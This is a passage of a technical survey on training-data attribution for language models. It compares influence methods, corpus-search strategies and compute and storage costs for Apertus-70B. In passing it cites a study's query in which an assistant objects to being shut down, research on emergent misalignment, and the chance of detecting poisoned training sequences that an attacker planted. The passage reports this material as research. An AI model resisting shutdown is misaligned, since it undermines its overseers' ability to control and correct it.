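| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per mask | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per mask | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
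| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |

The difference between full AdamW-influence and MAGIC is too small to rank them with only 50 removals. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is more useful. AdamW-influence with large masks was clearly more accurate than EK-FAC and about 20 times as fast, though these times exclude the training run.

The large masks also need a lot of storage. Ten masks with 8,192 entries each keep 81,920 numbers per layer. If each of OLMo-3-7B's 224 attention and feed-forward matrices counts as a layer, that is 37 MB per sequence at two bytes per number. LoGra stores 1.8 MB for a sequence four times as long. The small masks would need about 2.3 MB per sequence, but they lose most of the accuracy advantage over EK-FAC.

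The test conditions were very far from those of pretraining. Each model trained on 65,536 tokens in 16 updates, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. C4, the corpus Chang and colleagues indexed, is about 2.4 million times as large. The models had already finished pretraining, so the test doesn't cover the early period when parameters change fastest. Errors grow with the learning rate and the number of steps, so the correlation of 0.633 may not hold for a full run.

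### What to decide before training starts

A developer who knows the queries in advance can score them during training and store almost nothing but the scores. To answer queries that arrive later, the developer has to choose which layers to record, how many numbers to keep, and whether to use a projection or a mask. The random projection or mask has to stay the same throughout the run and for every later query. The developer can't enlarge a stored projection afterward, or recover Adam's scaling from it if the hooks didn't apply that scaling before projecting.

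| What the developer keeps | What is possible later | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint and training text | EK-FAC, LoGra or TrackStar, after a new gradient pass | Any record of how the model changed during training |
| Several checkpoints and the learning rates | TracIn or SOURCE, after new gradient passes | Exact gradients between checkpoints |
| Projected gradients from every step | Data value embeddings for any query | An exact correction for Adam |
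| Masked gradients and optimiser states from every step | AdamW-influence for any query | Gradient entries outside the masks |
| Checkpoints with optimiser states, the exact data order and all random settings | A replay of any part of training, with new hooks | Nothing, if the replay is exact |

The last option requires little storage at first. An eight-byte identifier for each of C4's 365 million passages would take up 2.9 GB per epoch, compared with 96 TB for TrackStar's index. But replaying part of a run later takes as much compute as training that part again, and it is impossible without the data order and random settings.

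Reinforcement learning carries an additional risk because the model generates some of its own training text, which may be lost if it isn't saved. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), the training logs contained hashes of the model's attempts instead of the text. The researchers couldn't compute gradients for the original attempts, so they had to generate new attempts from a saved checkpoint.

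## Searching only part of the training data

The compute for a gradient pass is proportional to the number of candidates, so a developer who lacks the compute to score a whole corpus can score part of it. That part might be a shortlist of texts that share words with the query, a random sample, the top choices of a model that needs less compute, or the data from one stage of training. Each of these searches returns a ranked list, but the list doesn't show whether the most influential examples were among the candidates.

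### Keyword filtering

Grosse and colleagues tested a keyword filter called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), in a version close to BM25. It gives each token a weight that depends on how rare the token is:

weight = log((C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Here C is the number of sequences in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a billion sequences, a token that appears in 1,000 of them has a weight of 13.8, and one that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A sequence's score is the total weight of the query tokens it contains, so sharing one rare token counts as much as sharing about 20 common ones. Each token counts only once, however often the sequence repeats it.

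For each query, the researchers computed gradients for only the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences. An unfiltered scan of ten million sequences takes 20 times as many gradients per query, even when 50 queries share the scan.

The filter favours texts that share words with the query, which seriously biases results for large models. In one query, a user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false. The assistant replies that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister and has made Nickelback the official government band. For the 810-million-parameter model, an influential passage discussed Nickelback's Grammy nomination. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 50 sequences contained political satire, fake news and parodies, including a piece about Brexit dividing a Scottish island into rival territories. A keyword filter would tend to keep the Nickelback passage and drop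 the satire, making the large model appear to generalise as superficially as the small one.

Some abstractly related sequences still pass the filter. For the shutdown query, where the assistant objected to being switched off, the most influential of the 10,000 sequences for the large model was a dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person struggling through the day. But Grosse and colleagues point out that filtering makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential sequences, the cause could be a real difference in influence or just different keyword matches.

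Keyword scores are also a poor substitute for influence. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool and tested how well several methods predicted its performance on five benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.05 for BM25, 0.12 for TRAK and 0.17 for TracIn. Their own method, which uses output-layer features that take little compute and accounts for redundancy between similar examples, scored 0.36. A filter has an easier task, because it only has to keep the influential examples in its shortlist. Keywords may also work better for a query about a named person than for a whole benchmark.

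### Random sampling

A random sample doesn't favour any kind of text, but it leaves out almost all of the corpus. In most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5.1 billion tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the series their models came from and reports that pretraining used 850 billion tokens, so the scan covered about 0.6 per cent of the training text. The two papers list different sizes for the middle two models, but both include the 52-billion-parameter model.

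Grosse and colleagues had estimated that 5 million sequences would be enough for most queries, meaning that the sample would contain ten sequences at least as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. This standard compares the sample with the filter, not with the whole corpus. At that rate, the corpus of about 1.66 billion sequences would contain roughly 3,300 sequences that influential, and each top ten would be about 0.3 per cent of them. The filter needs only a 500th of the gradients to find its ten, but both searches miss nearly all of these sequences.

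The estimate of 5 million relies on a fitted curve. The researchers scanned 5 million sequences, took the 500 highest scores for each query, and compared several formulas for how quickly high scores become rare. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the chance that a score exceeds x is proportional to x^−β, so doubling x always divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries.

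The paper gives an exponent, α, for several queries but uses it inconsistently. The printed formula makes the chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−α, so the shutdown query's α of 2.28 would give a finite standard deviation. Yet Grosse and colleagues state that the standard deviation is infinite for this query, which is true only if α describes the density of scores at x, as is conventional. The chance of exceeding x is then proportional to x^−(α−1), so β is 1.28.

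The choice of convention greatly affects any extrapolation to the whole corpus. The corpus has 166 times as many sequences as a scan of ten million, so its highest score should typically be 166^(1/β) times the highest in the scan. For the shutdown query, that is about 54 times with β = 1.28 but only 9 times with β = 2.28. Regardless of the curve, about 165 unscanned sequences would, on average, outrank the best one in a random sample of this size.

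This limits what the scan can show about how widely influence is spread. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the eight queries, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that these outputs drew on many training examples. But if the highest score in a scan was 0.1, the power law for the shutdown query would put the highest score in the corpus at around 5. A curve fitted to 500 scores may not hold that far beyond them. Still, a few unscanned sequences could have mattered much more than any in the sample, and the researchers think they probably missed more influential ones.

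Influence was quite concentrated within the sample. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

### What a search that finds nothing can establish

A random sample of 1 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of including any given sequence. If m sequences are responsible for a behaviour, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵐ. The table also gives the chances for a sample of 0.6 per cent, the share that Grosse and colleagues scanned:

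| Sequences responsible | Expected number in a 1% sample | Chance of at least one, 1% sample | Chance of at least one, 0.6% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 45% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A small sample works well for a behaviour that the model learned from thousands of texts. If 5,000 sequences were responsible, the developer would find about 50, enough to see what they have in common. If half of those 50 were fiction, the developer could estimate fiction's share of all 5,000 to within about 14 percentage points. The sample would still miss 99 per cent of the responsible sequences, so the developer couldn't use it to list the texts to delete.

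If an attacker planted five sequences, the same sample would miss all of them 95 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the developer would have to search 45 per cent of the corpus. If the attacker planted only one sequence, the developer would have to search 95 per cent of the corpus for the same chance of finding it.

If a 1 per cent sample contains no responsible sequence, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the corpus contains fewer than about 300. For a 0.6 per cent sample, the limit is about 500. These limits assume that the attribution method recognises every responsible sequence it scores, and they double if it recognises only half. Finding none can therefore be evidence against a widespread cause, but it does very little to rule out a rare one.

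### Exact text search

Exact text search can cover the whole corpus because it doesn't use the model at all. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine based on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. In "to be or not to be", the six positions sort as follows:

| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
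| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

Both occurrences of "to be", at positions 5 and 1, are next to each other in the list. All occurrences of a phrase form one continuous block, so the software can find the block by repeatedly halving the list. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings.

The infini-gram index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the text and 5 for the position, which is about an eighty-fifth of what TrackStar stores per token. An index of four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens takes about 35 TB. It can stay on disk and be searched without a graphics processor. Counting the occurrences of a phrase in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

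OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to trace a model's output to its training data. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes how it works. For each token of the output, the software finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It runs these searches in parallel, discards any match that lies inside a longer one, and shows the source documents for the long matches that remain. Liu reports that this works in real time over trillions of tokens. The matches shown to users average 10.4 tokens.

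Liu's later system, infini-gram mini, can handle even larger corpora because it compresses the index. It needs a twelfth of the storage, and he and his colleagues used it to index 83 TB of text. Duplicate text can slow building the index. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that building the suffix array took significantly longer for the Pile, where over 60 per cent of documents are duplicates, than for another corpus, DCLM-baseline.

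Exact search can show that a sentence appears in the training data, which helps check whether a model copied it. But it misses paraphrases and translations, and a ten-token match doesn't show that the document influenced the output. Keyword search has a similar weakness. In the TrackStar experiments, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, but training on those passages raised the probability of the answer much less than training on the ones TrackStar found.

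### Embedding search before gradient scoring

Embedding search can find paraphrases of a query, so a developer can use it to select the training examples closest in meaning and compute gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier method that selected candidates by nearest neighbours and compare it to their own keyword filter. Gradient scoring can reorder the shortlist but can't recover examples that the embedding search missed, so the share of influential examples that reach the shortlist matters more than their order on it.

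*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains an embedding model to imitate gradients. The method computes gradients from the target model for a small set of texts, ranks the training texts by how similar their gradients are to each query's, and trains the embedding model to reproduce that ranking. Each new candidate then needs only one pass through the embedding model. This model has 68 million parameters and processed texts 35 times as fast as LoGra did on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B.

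They compared Influcoder with other methods on a 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B. One test searched 5,473 candidates for examples that expressed particular facts. The other searched 10,000 conversations for 66 toxic ones and scored the ranking from 0 to 1. LESS is the gradient method that works from a small set of added parameters:

| Method | Share of relevant examples in the top 50, facts | Ranking score, toxic examples | Time, toxic examples |
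|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.35 | 0.29 | Not given |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.28 | 0.54 | 126 s |
| Influcoder | 0.46 | 0.65 | 126 s, plus 247 s of preparation |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.66 | 4,801 s |

A shortlist of 50 from ordinary embeddings would have lost nearly three quarters of the examples that expressed a fact. Influcoder came close to LESS on both tasks and was much faster, but its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text it didn't see in training. It also imitates plain gradient similarity, without the curvature correction. Kachler and colleagues don't know how much larger the target model can be before a small network can no longer imitate it. These tests used at most 10,000 candidates, so TRAK's failure on 19.6 million sentences is another reason for caution.

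Different filters miss different examples, so a developer could merge the shortlists from several filters before computing gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever kind supports their claim. The developer could also add a random sample of the training data to the shortlists. If many sequences in the sample score as high as the shortlisted ones, the filters have missed a lot.

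### Smaller models as proxies

Another way to make a shortlist is to compute gradients on a smaller model, called a proxy. The simplest choice is a smaller model from the same family. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, instead build a proxy from the target model with a method called IProX:

1. Replace each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. The compression gives priority to directions in which the layer's inputs and output gradients are large, since errors there would change the influence scores most.
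2. Train the proxy briefly so that its gradients and outputs match the target's.

For Llama 3.2 3B, calculating influence took about 90 minutes on one processor. With IProX it took 38 to 44 minutes, plus less than 10 minutes to build the proxy. To judge the result, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the 5 per cent of examples that each method ranked highest, then averaged its scores on three benchmarks:

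| Model used to choose the data | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, the target | 3 billion | 49.05 |
| IProX | 2.5 billion | 48.97 |
| IProX | 1.8 billion | 47.94 |
| IProX | 1.3 billion | 47.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 47.35 |

The smallest IProX proxy was barely better than the ready-made model. It can't shrink much further, because earlier research found that model quality drops sharply when the thin matrices keep less than about 10 per cent of the original rank. Halving the compute is useful, but searching trillions of tokens would still take a lot of it. The benchmark scores also don't measure whether the proxy found the same influential examples as the target.

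Small and large models tend to respond similarly to broad changes in training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different data mixtures. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated closely with those of a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models.

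The experiments on attribution to individual examples used only image classifiers. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from a proxy model 1,000 times smaller than the target model had a linear datamodeling score of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The difference is small, but both scores are low, and language models may behave differently.

The evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on 5,900 examples of bad advice and compared the examples' influence rankings across models. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice,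 some correlations were negative. Training runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

A shortlist of the proxy's top 10 per cent would contain about half of the target's top 1 per cent if proxy and target scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, it would contain about nine tenths. These figures are only a rough guide, because real influence scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

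Retraining experiments supported using the target model's own scores. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Retraining without the 20 per cent of examples that its own scores ranked as most influential lowered this to about 40 per cent, and retraining without the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. The gap between these two results was generally smaller when the examples were chosen using other models' scores.

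*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used rankings from a small proxy model, OLMo 2 1B, to choose training examples to rewrite for three other models, some of them much larger. The chosen examples remained useful, though they sometimes had more effect and sometimes less than examples chosen with the target model's own ranking. For a specific output, however, Grosse and colleagues found very different top sequences at 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Proxies therefore seem better suited to selecting large groups of examples than to finding the few behind one output.

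### Searching one stage of training

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a developer can often search them in full. Paulo and colleagues scored all 5,900 of their examples, and the largest index in the LoRIF experiments covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B. A full search avoids the sampling problem, but only for behaviour that fine-tuning caused.

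The top-ranked fine-tuning examples may explain when a behaviour appeared but not where it came from. One hypothesis about emergent misalignment is that bad advice strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, the examples Paulo and colleagues identified triggered the persona, but the texts the model learned it from are in the pretraining corpus. A search of the fine-tuning data would return ten top-ranked examples whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the ranking alone can't show whether the behaviour originated in pretraining. A search limited to pretraining data, as in the 52-billion-parameter study, may find the source of a behaviour but can't identify the fine-tuning examples that triggered it.

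Even within fine-tuning data, a low score doesn't mean that an example is harmless. Models trained on only the least influential 20 per cent of the bad advice still became misaligned. Removing a random 20 per cent hardly changed the outcome. Some examples contributed much more than others, but the influence was spread widely enough that removing the top-ranked 20 per cent reduced the misalignment without eliminating it.

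Reinforcement learning has no fixed corpus to search. The model generates attempts at a task, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The candidates for the search are these attempts, which don't exist until training begins. A developer could save and index them all, but the index would not capture how later attempts depend on earlier training. Removing a task early in training would change the model, which would then generate different attempts at every later task.

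The attempts also depend on one another within a single step. Some algorithms weight each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If one of ten attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the success gets a weight of 0.9 and each failure gets −0.1. Without the success, the other nine would all earn the average reward and get a weight of zero, so removing one attempt would cancel the effect of all ten. A developer can avoid this by treating the whole group as one candidate, but the search then identifies only the task, not the attempt that mattered.

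## Estimated cost for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens

Apertus-70B is a good model for estimating the cost of a full search. Its developers released the training data, code, and intermediate and final checkpoints, and Li and colleagues have already indexed its fine-tuning data. The estimate below extrapolates from published measurements to the whole pretraining corpus. None of the papers cited here gives the totals, and nobody appears to have run a search of this size.

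### The training run

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) puts the compute for pretraining its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token would give 6.3 × 10²⁴, and attention accounts for most of the difference.

The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 processors. This is consistent with the reported speed of 723 tokens per second per processor, at which 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours. The 6 million figure excludes failures, downtime and slow early runs. With overheads, the developers estimate that the model would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The percentages below use 6 million GPU-hours as the training compute. Using 8.8 million would lower them by about a third.

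### The gradient pass

Li and colleagues needed 360 H200-hours to build LoGra's index of the 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which contain at most 1.95 billion tokens after truncation to 512 tokens each. Each GPU therefore processed up to 1,500 tokens per second. The pretraining corpus is about 7,700 times as large, so at that speed the gradient pass would take 2.78 million GPU-hours, or 46 per cent of the training run. The H200 and GH200 use the same generation of GPU, so their hours are roughly comparable.

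This figure is probably too low because it is calculated as if every fine-tuning example were a full 512 tokens long. If the examples averaged 350 tokens, the pass would take 4.1 million GPU-hours.

The training run provides a separate check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 80 per cent parallel efficiency at 4,096 processors, so a fifth of the potential speed was lost to communication and other overheads of scale. Small groups of processors working independently could avoid most of that loss and reach about 900 tokens per second per processor. Skipping the weight gradient reduces the work from 6 operations per parameter to 4 and raises the speed to about 1,360.

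The *dattri-LLM* benchmark gives slower rates. For its 110-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC on projected gradients would take about 390,000 H200-hours per trillion tokens, or 5.8 million for the corpus. Scaling that down to 70 billion parameters gives 3.7 million. The benchmark also included a 72-billion-parameter model, which is a closer match:

| Basis | Tokens per processor-second | GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | Share of training run |
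|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra index of Apertus-70B | Up to 1,500 | At least 2.8 million | 46% |
| Apertus-70B training speed, adjusted | 1,360 | 3.1 million | 51% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, plain products | 1,100 | 3.8 million | 63% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC | 920 | 4.5 million | 75% |

The last two rows probably overstate the cost, because the benchmark run was so short. A range of 2.8 to 4.5 million GPU-hours is reasonable. On the 4,096 GPUs used for training, the pass would take 28 to 46 days. At the 560 watts per GPU that the developers assume, it would use 1.6 to 2.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 gigawatt-hours for training.

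Extrapolating from 3.8 million sequences to 29 billion assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the number of candidates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports roughly proportional growth for every gradient method tested, though on far smaller sets. In its tests on one A100, each additional 1,000 documents took 0.54 hours with TRAK and 7.7 hours with EK-FAC.

Searching a small model's training data can also take much more processor time than a single gradient pass would suggest. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), fitting EK-FAC and scoring the data for five small models took 190 hours on L40S processors, or about 38 hours per model. One epoch of training took about 0.6 hours on an H100. The L40S is slower than the H100, but not 60 times slower, so the method must have needed much more computation than one pass or used the processors far less efficiently.

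### Storage and prices

The two LoRIF indexes that Li and colleagues built for Apertus-70B take up 94 KB and 377 KB per example. A pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 29.3 billion sequences of 512 tokens, so the indexes would take up 2.8 and 11 petabytes. At 262 KB per passage, a TrackStar index would take up 7.7 petabytes. These estimates hold only if searching 29 billion candidates requires no more numbers per gradient than searching 3.8 million, which nobody has tested.

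*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) gives the size of the tokenised training text as about 63 terabytes. The small index would therefore be about 44 times as large as the text, and the large index about 175 times. The developers trained the model on the Alps supercomputer, which has a 5-petabyte flash system and a 100-petabyte hard-disk system. The small index would fill more than half of the flash storage. The large one would have to go on the hard disks and would fill 11 per cent of them.

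Hard disks could also make searches slow and unpredictable. During training, many processors read the text at once, and the speed of the disk system varied so much that the engineers moved the text to flash. A search would read at least 44 times as much data.

Published processor prices vary by about a factor of two. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, assumes €2 per hour for an A100. Choe and colleagues gave a cloud price of about $4 for the same processor in 2024. The table below assumes $3 per H200-hour, a round figure between the two. For storage, it uses Choe and colleagues' price of $0.03 per terabyte per hour, or about $22,000 per petabyte per month. Fast flash storage could cost more.

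| Share of corpus | GPU-hours | Processor cost | Share of training run | Index | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 278–452 | $830–1,360 | 0.005–0.008% | 0.28–1.1 TB | $6–24 |
| 0.1% | 2,780–4,520 | $8,300–13,600 | 0.05–0.08% | 2.8–11 TB | $60–240 |
| 1% | 27,800–45,200 | $83,000–136,000 | 0.5–0.8% | 28–110 TB | $600–2,400 |
| 10% | 278,000–452,000 | $0.83–1.36 million | 5–8% | 0.28–1.1 PB | $6,000–24,000 |
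| 100% | 2.78–4.52 million | $8.3–13.6 million | 46–75% | 2.8–11 PB | $60,000–240,000 |

At the same hourly price, the training run would cost $18 million. Computing the gradients costs far more than storing them. Storing even the large index would take almost three years to cost as much as the cheapest gradient pass. Building LoRIF's indexes took 3 to 11 per cent longer than building LoGra's, a difference well within the range in the table.

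The table also leaves out the compute needed to check the results. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, training 275 models took about 5,700 H100-hours, and 270 of those models were used to validate the attributions. For Apertus-70B, retraining once without the top-ranked sequences would take another 6 million GPU-hours.

### Answering questions with the index

Scoring 1,000 queries against the whole corpus would take 20 days with the small index and 75 days with the large one, assuming the same set-up and the search speeds that Li and colleagues measured on the fine-tuning data.

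More machines shorten the wait almost in proportion to their number. Each can hold part of the index, score the queries against that part, and return its highest-ranked results for merging:

| Machines | Small index, 1,000 queries | Large index, 1,000 queries | Index data on each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 75 days | 2.8 or 11 PB |
| 100 | 4.8 hours | 18 hours | 28 or 110 TB |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 1.8 hours | 2.8 or 11 TB |

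Li and colleagues used a server with a 7-terabyte drive, so 1,000 such machines could hold the small index but not the large one.

Splitting the index shortens the search but doesn't reduce the total work. Each batch of 1,000 queries would take about 480 GPU-hours with the small index and 1,800 with the large one, or roughly $1.40 and $5.40 per query. A million queries in batches of that size would take 480,000 or 1.8 million GPU-hours, so heavy use of the large index could eventually cost as much as building it.

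Running a single query would take nearly as long as running 1,000 together. In the Apertus-70B tests, the LoGra index and both the small and large LoRIF indexes loaded at 1.6 to 1.8 gigabytes per second, which suggests that reading the data took most of the time. The cost per query therefore depends heavily on how many queries the developer can collect before each search.

Without a stored index, every new batch of queries would cost another 2.8 million GPU-hours or more.

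### Sequence length, utilisation and checkpoints

Changing the sequence length affects storage far more than compute, because the index keeps the same number of values for every sequence, whatever its length. Indexing at 4,096 tokens, the length used for most of Apertus-70B's training, would reduce storage to 0.35–1.4 petabytes and make searches eight times as fast, while attention would add only about 5 per cent to the gradient computation. Indexing at 128 tokens would increase storage to 11–44 petabytes.

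Attribution is less precise for long sequences because a single score for 4,096 tokens doesn't show which paragraph mattered. The gradient also sums contributions from the whole text. Chang and colleagues suspect that TrackStar sometimes retrieves long or repetitive passages because many slightly relevant statements can add up to a high score.

The number of GPU-hours also depends on utilisation, which is the share of a processor's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. The conversion is

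GPU-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

At 4 operations per parameter per token, searching the Apertus corpus takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table applies utilisation rates from several training runs to the search. The Llama 3.1 figures appear in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the Apertus figure follows from its operation count and GPU-hours:

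| Training run | Utilisation | H200-hours for the search at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2, average | 21% | 5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | 32% | 3.7 million |
| Llama 3.1, low end | 38% | 3.1 million |
| Llama 3.1, high end | 43% | 2.7 million |

A newer processor can do more work per hour even at low utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives a utilisation of 21 per cent, but on the B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The B300 therefore performs about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 310 trillion for the Apertus run. At that rate, the search would take about 2.5 million B300-hours.

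Using several checkpoints multiplies both compute and storage. Scoring every Apertus sequence at six checkpoints, the number used in the SOURCE experiments, would take 17 to 27 million GPU-hours, about three to five times as many as the training run. Storing all the gradients would take 17 to 66 petabytes.

Each new version of a model needs a new index, because an index describes only the parameters used to compute it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that continuing the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.5 million GPU-hours. Rebuilding the index of the original corpus for the updated model would take at least 2.8 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as the update.

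Recording gradients during the original run would take much less compute. *Traceprop* reports an 11.3 per cent slowdown for fine-tuning, which would add about 680,000 GPU-hours to the Apertus run, though nobody has measured the slowdown in full pretraining at this scale. The scoring method would also need adapting, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the AdEMAMix optimiser. It keeps a second running average of the gradients, so formulas designed for AdamW don't exactly describe how each example changed the model.

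### The largest current models

Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish their parameter or token counts, so any estimate for those models must assume an amount of training compute. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times the Apertus figure, a gradient pass would take two thirds as many operations as the run itself. At LoGra's indexing speed, the pass would take about 44 million H200-hours and cost about $130 million. The size of the index depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so 30 trillion tokens would need 5.5 to 22 petabytes at the same number of bytes per sequence.

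In a mixture-of-experts model, the compute for a gradient pass depends only on the parameters each token uses. But each of the model's parallel blocks, called experts, has its own gradient and curvature, so memory and storage can grow with the total number of parameters.

Suppose a model has 60 layers with 256 experts each, and every token uses 8 experts per layer. Each expert has three weight matrices of 7,168 by 3,072. The experts then contain about 1 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion. Leaving out the attention layers, the model compares with Apertus-70B as follows:

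| | Apertus-70B | Hypothetical mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Operations for a pass over 15 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Uncompressed gradient, two bytes per number | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| EK-FAC statistics for feed-forward layers | 1.5 TB | 15 TB |
| Small LoRIF index, per sequence | 94 KB | 3.7 MB |
| Small LoRIF index, whole corpus | 2.8 PB | 108 PB |

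The gradient pass takes less than half as many operations, but the index is 39 times as large because LoRIF stores two vectors for every weight matrix. The experts have 46,080 matrices, whereas Apertus-70B has 480 in its attention and feed-forward layers. The pass may save proportionally less time than operations, because each expert processes only a small part of a batch and may use the hardware less efficiently.

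Skipping the experts that a sequence doesn't use would save little space. If tokens were routed independently and evenly, each expert would receive about 16 of a sequence's 512 tokens on average, and its chance of receiving none would be about one in 11 million. Real routing depends on the text, so some experts would receive no tokens from a given sequence, but most sequences would probably still produce gradients in a large share of the experts.

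TrackStar could keep the index small by combining the gradients of many experts before projection. At 262 KB per sequence, the corpus would again take 7.7 petabytes. But each stored number would represent about 15 million parameters, compared with 122,000 in the C4 index. Even in the C4 index, accuracy was still improving as the projection dimension increased.

The curvature also becomes harder to estimate. Each expert processes only one token in 32 on average, so fitting each expert's statistics on the same number of tokens would require 32 times as much text. Storing those statistics would take the memory of more than 100 H200 processors. None of the large-scale experiments covered here tested these methods on a model of this kind.

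### How much of the training data researchers have searched

Chang and colleagues note that before TrackStar, researchers studying models with billions of parameters had searched only small samples of the pretraining data, and for fewer than 100 outputs.

A method called STRIDE also covers a whole pretraining set, but without computing a gradient for each example. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, applied it to models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. It works as follows:

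1. Assign each training example to several of 1,000 overlapping random subsets.
2. For each subset, train a small add-on that adjusts the frozen model's output to predict that subset's text better, while changing its predictions on other text as little as possible.
3. Apply all 1,000 add-ons to the query and record how much each one changes the loss.
4. Find a small set of examples whose membership in the subsets would explain those changes.

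The last step resembles finding a few faulty items by testing overlapping groups instead of every item. In theory, the number of subsets needed is proportional to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number that influence the query. With k = 50, the expression gives 617 for the largest test, where n was 11.4 million, and only about 1,010 for the 29.3 billion sequences in the Apertus corpus. Dagli and colleagues report that their method achieves a higher linear datamodeling score than the best competing methods and runs more than 12 times as fast.

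STRIDE may not keep this advantage on a much larger corpus. If each of the 29.3 billion sequences belonged to 20 of 1,000 subsets, a subset would contain about 590 million sequences, and one small add-on would have to represent all of them. The method also assumes that very few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues found this pattern in their datasets, but in the scans by Grosse and colleagues, much of the positive influence came from sequences outside the top 1 per cent. One per cent of the Apertus corpus is 293 million sequences. The add-ons also only approximate retraining, because Dagli and colleagues fit them to the text in each subset, not to models retrained on it.

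The table lists how much pretraining data each of the main studies searched:

| Study | Model | Text searched | Share of pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 160 billion tokens | 100% |
| Wang, Mittal and colleagues | GPT-2 small | About 10 billion tokens | 100%, for a target chosen before training |
| Dagli and colleagues | Up to 1.38 billion parameters | 11.4 million examples | 100%, without individual gradients |
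| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | About 5.1 billion tokens | 0.6% |
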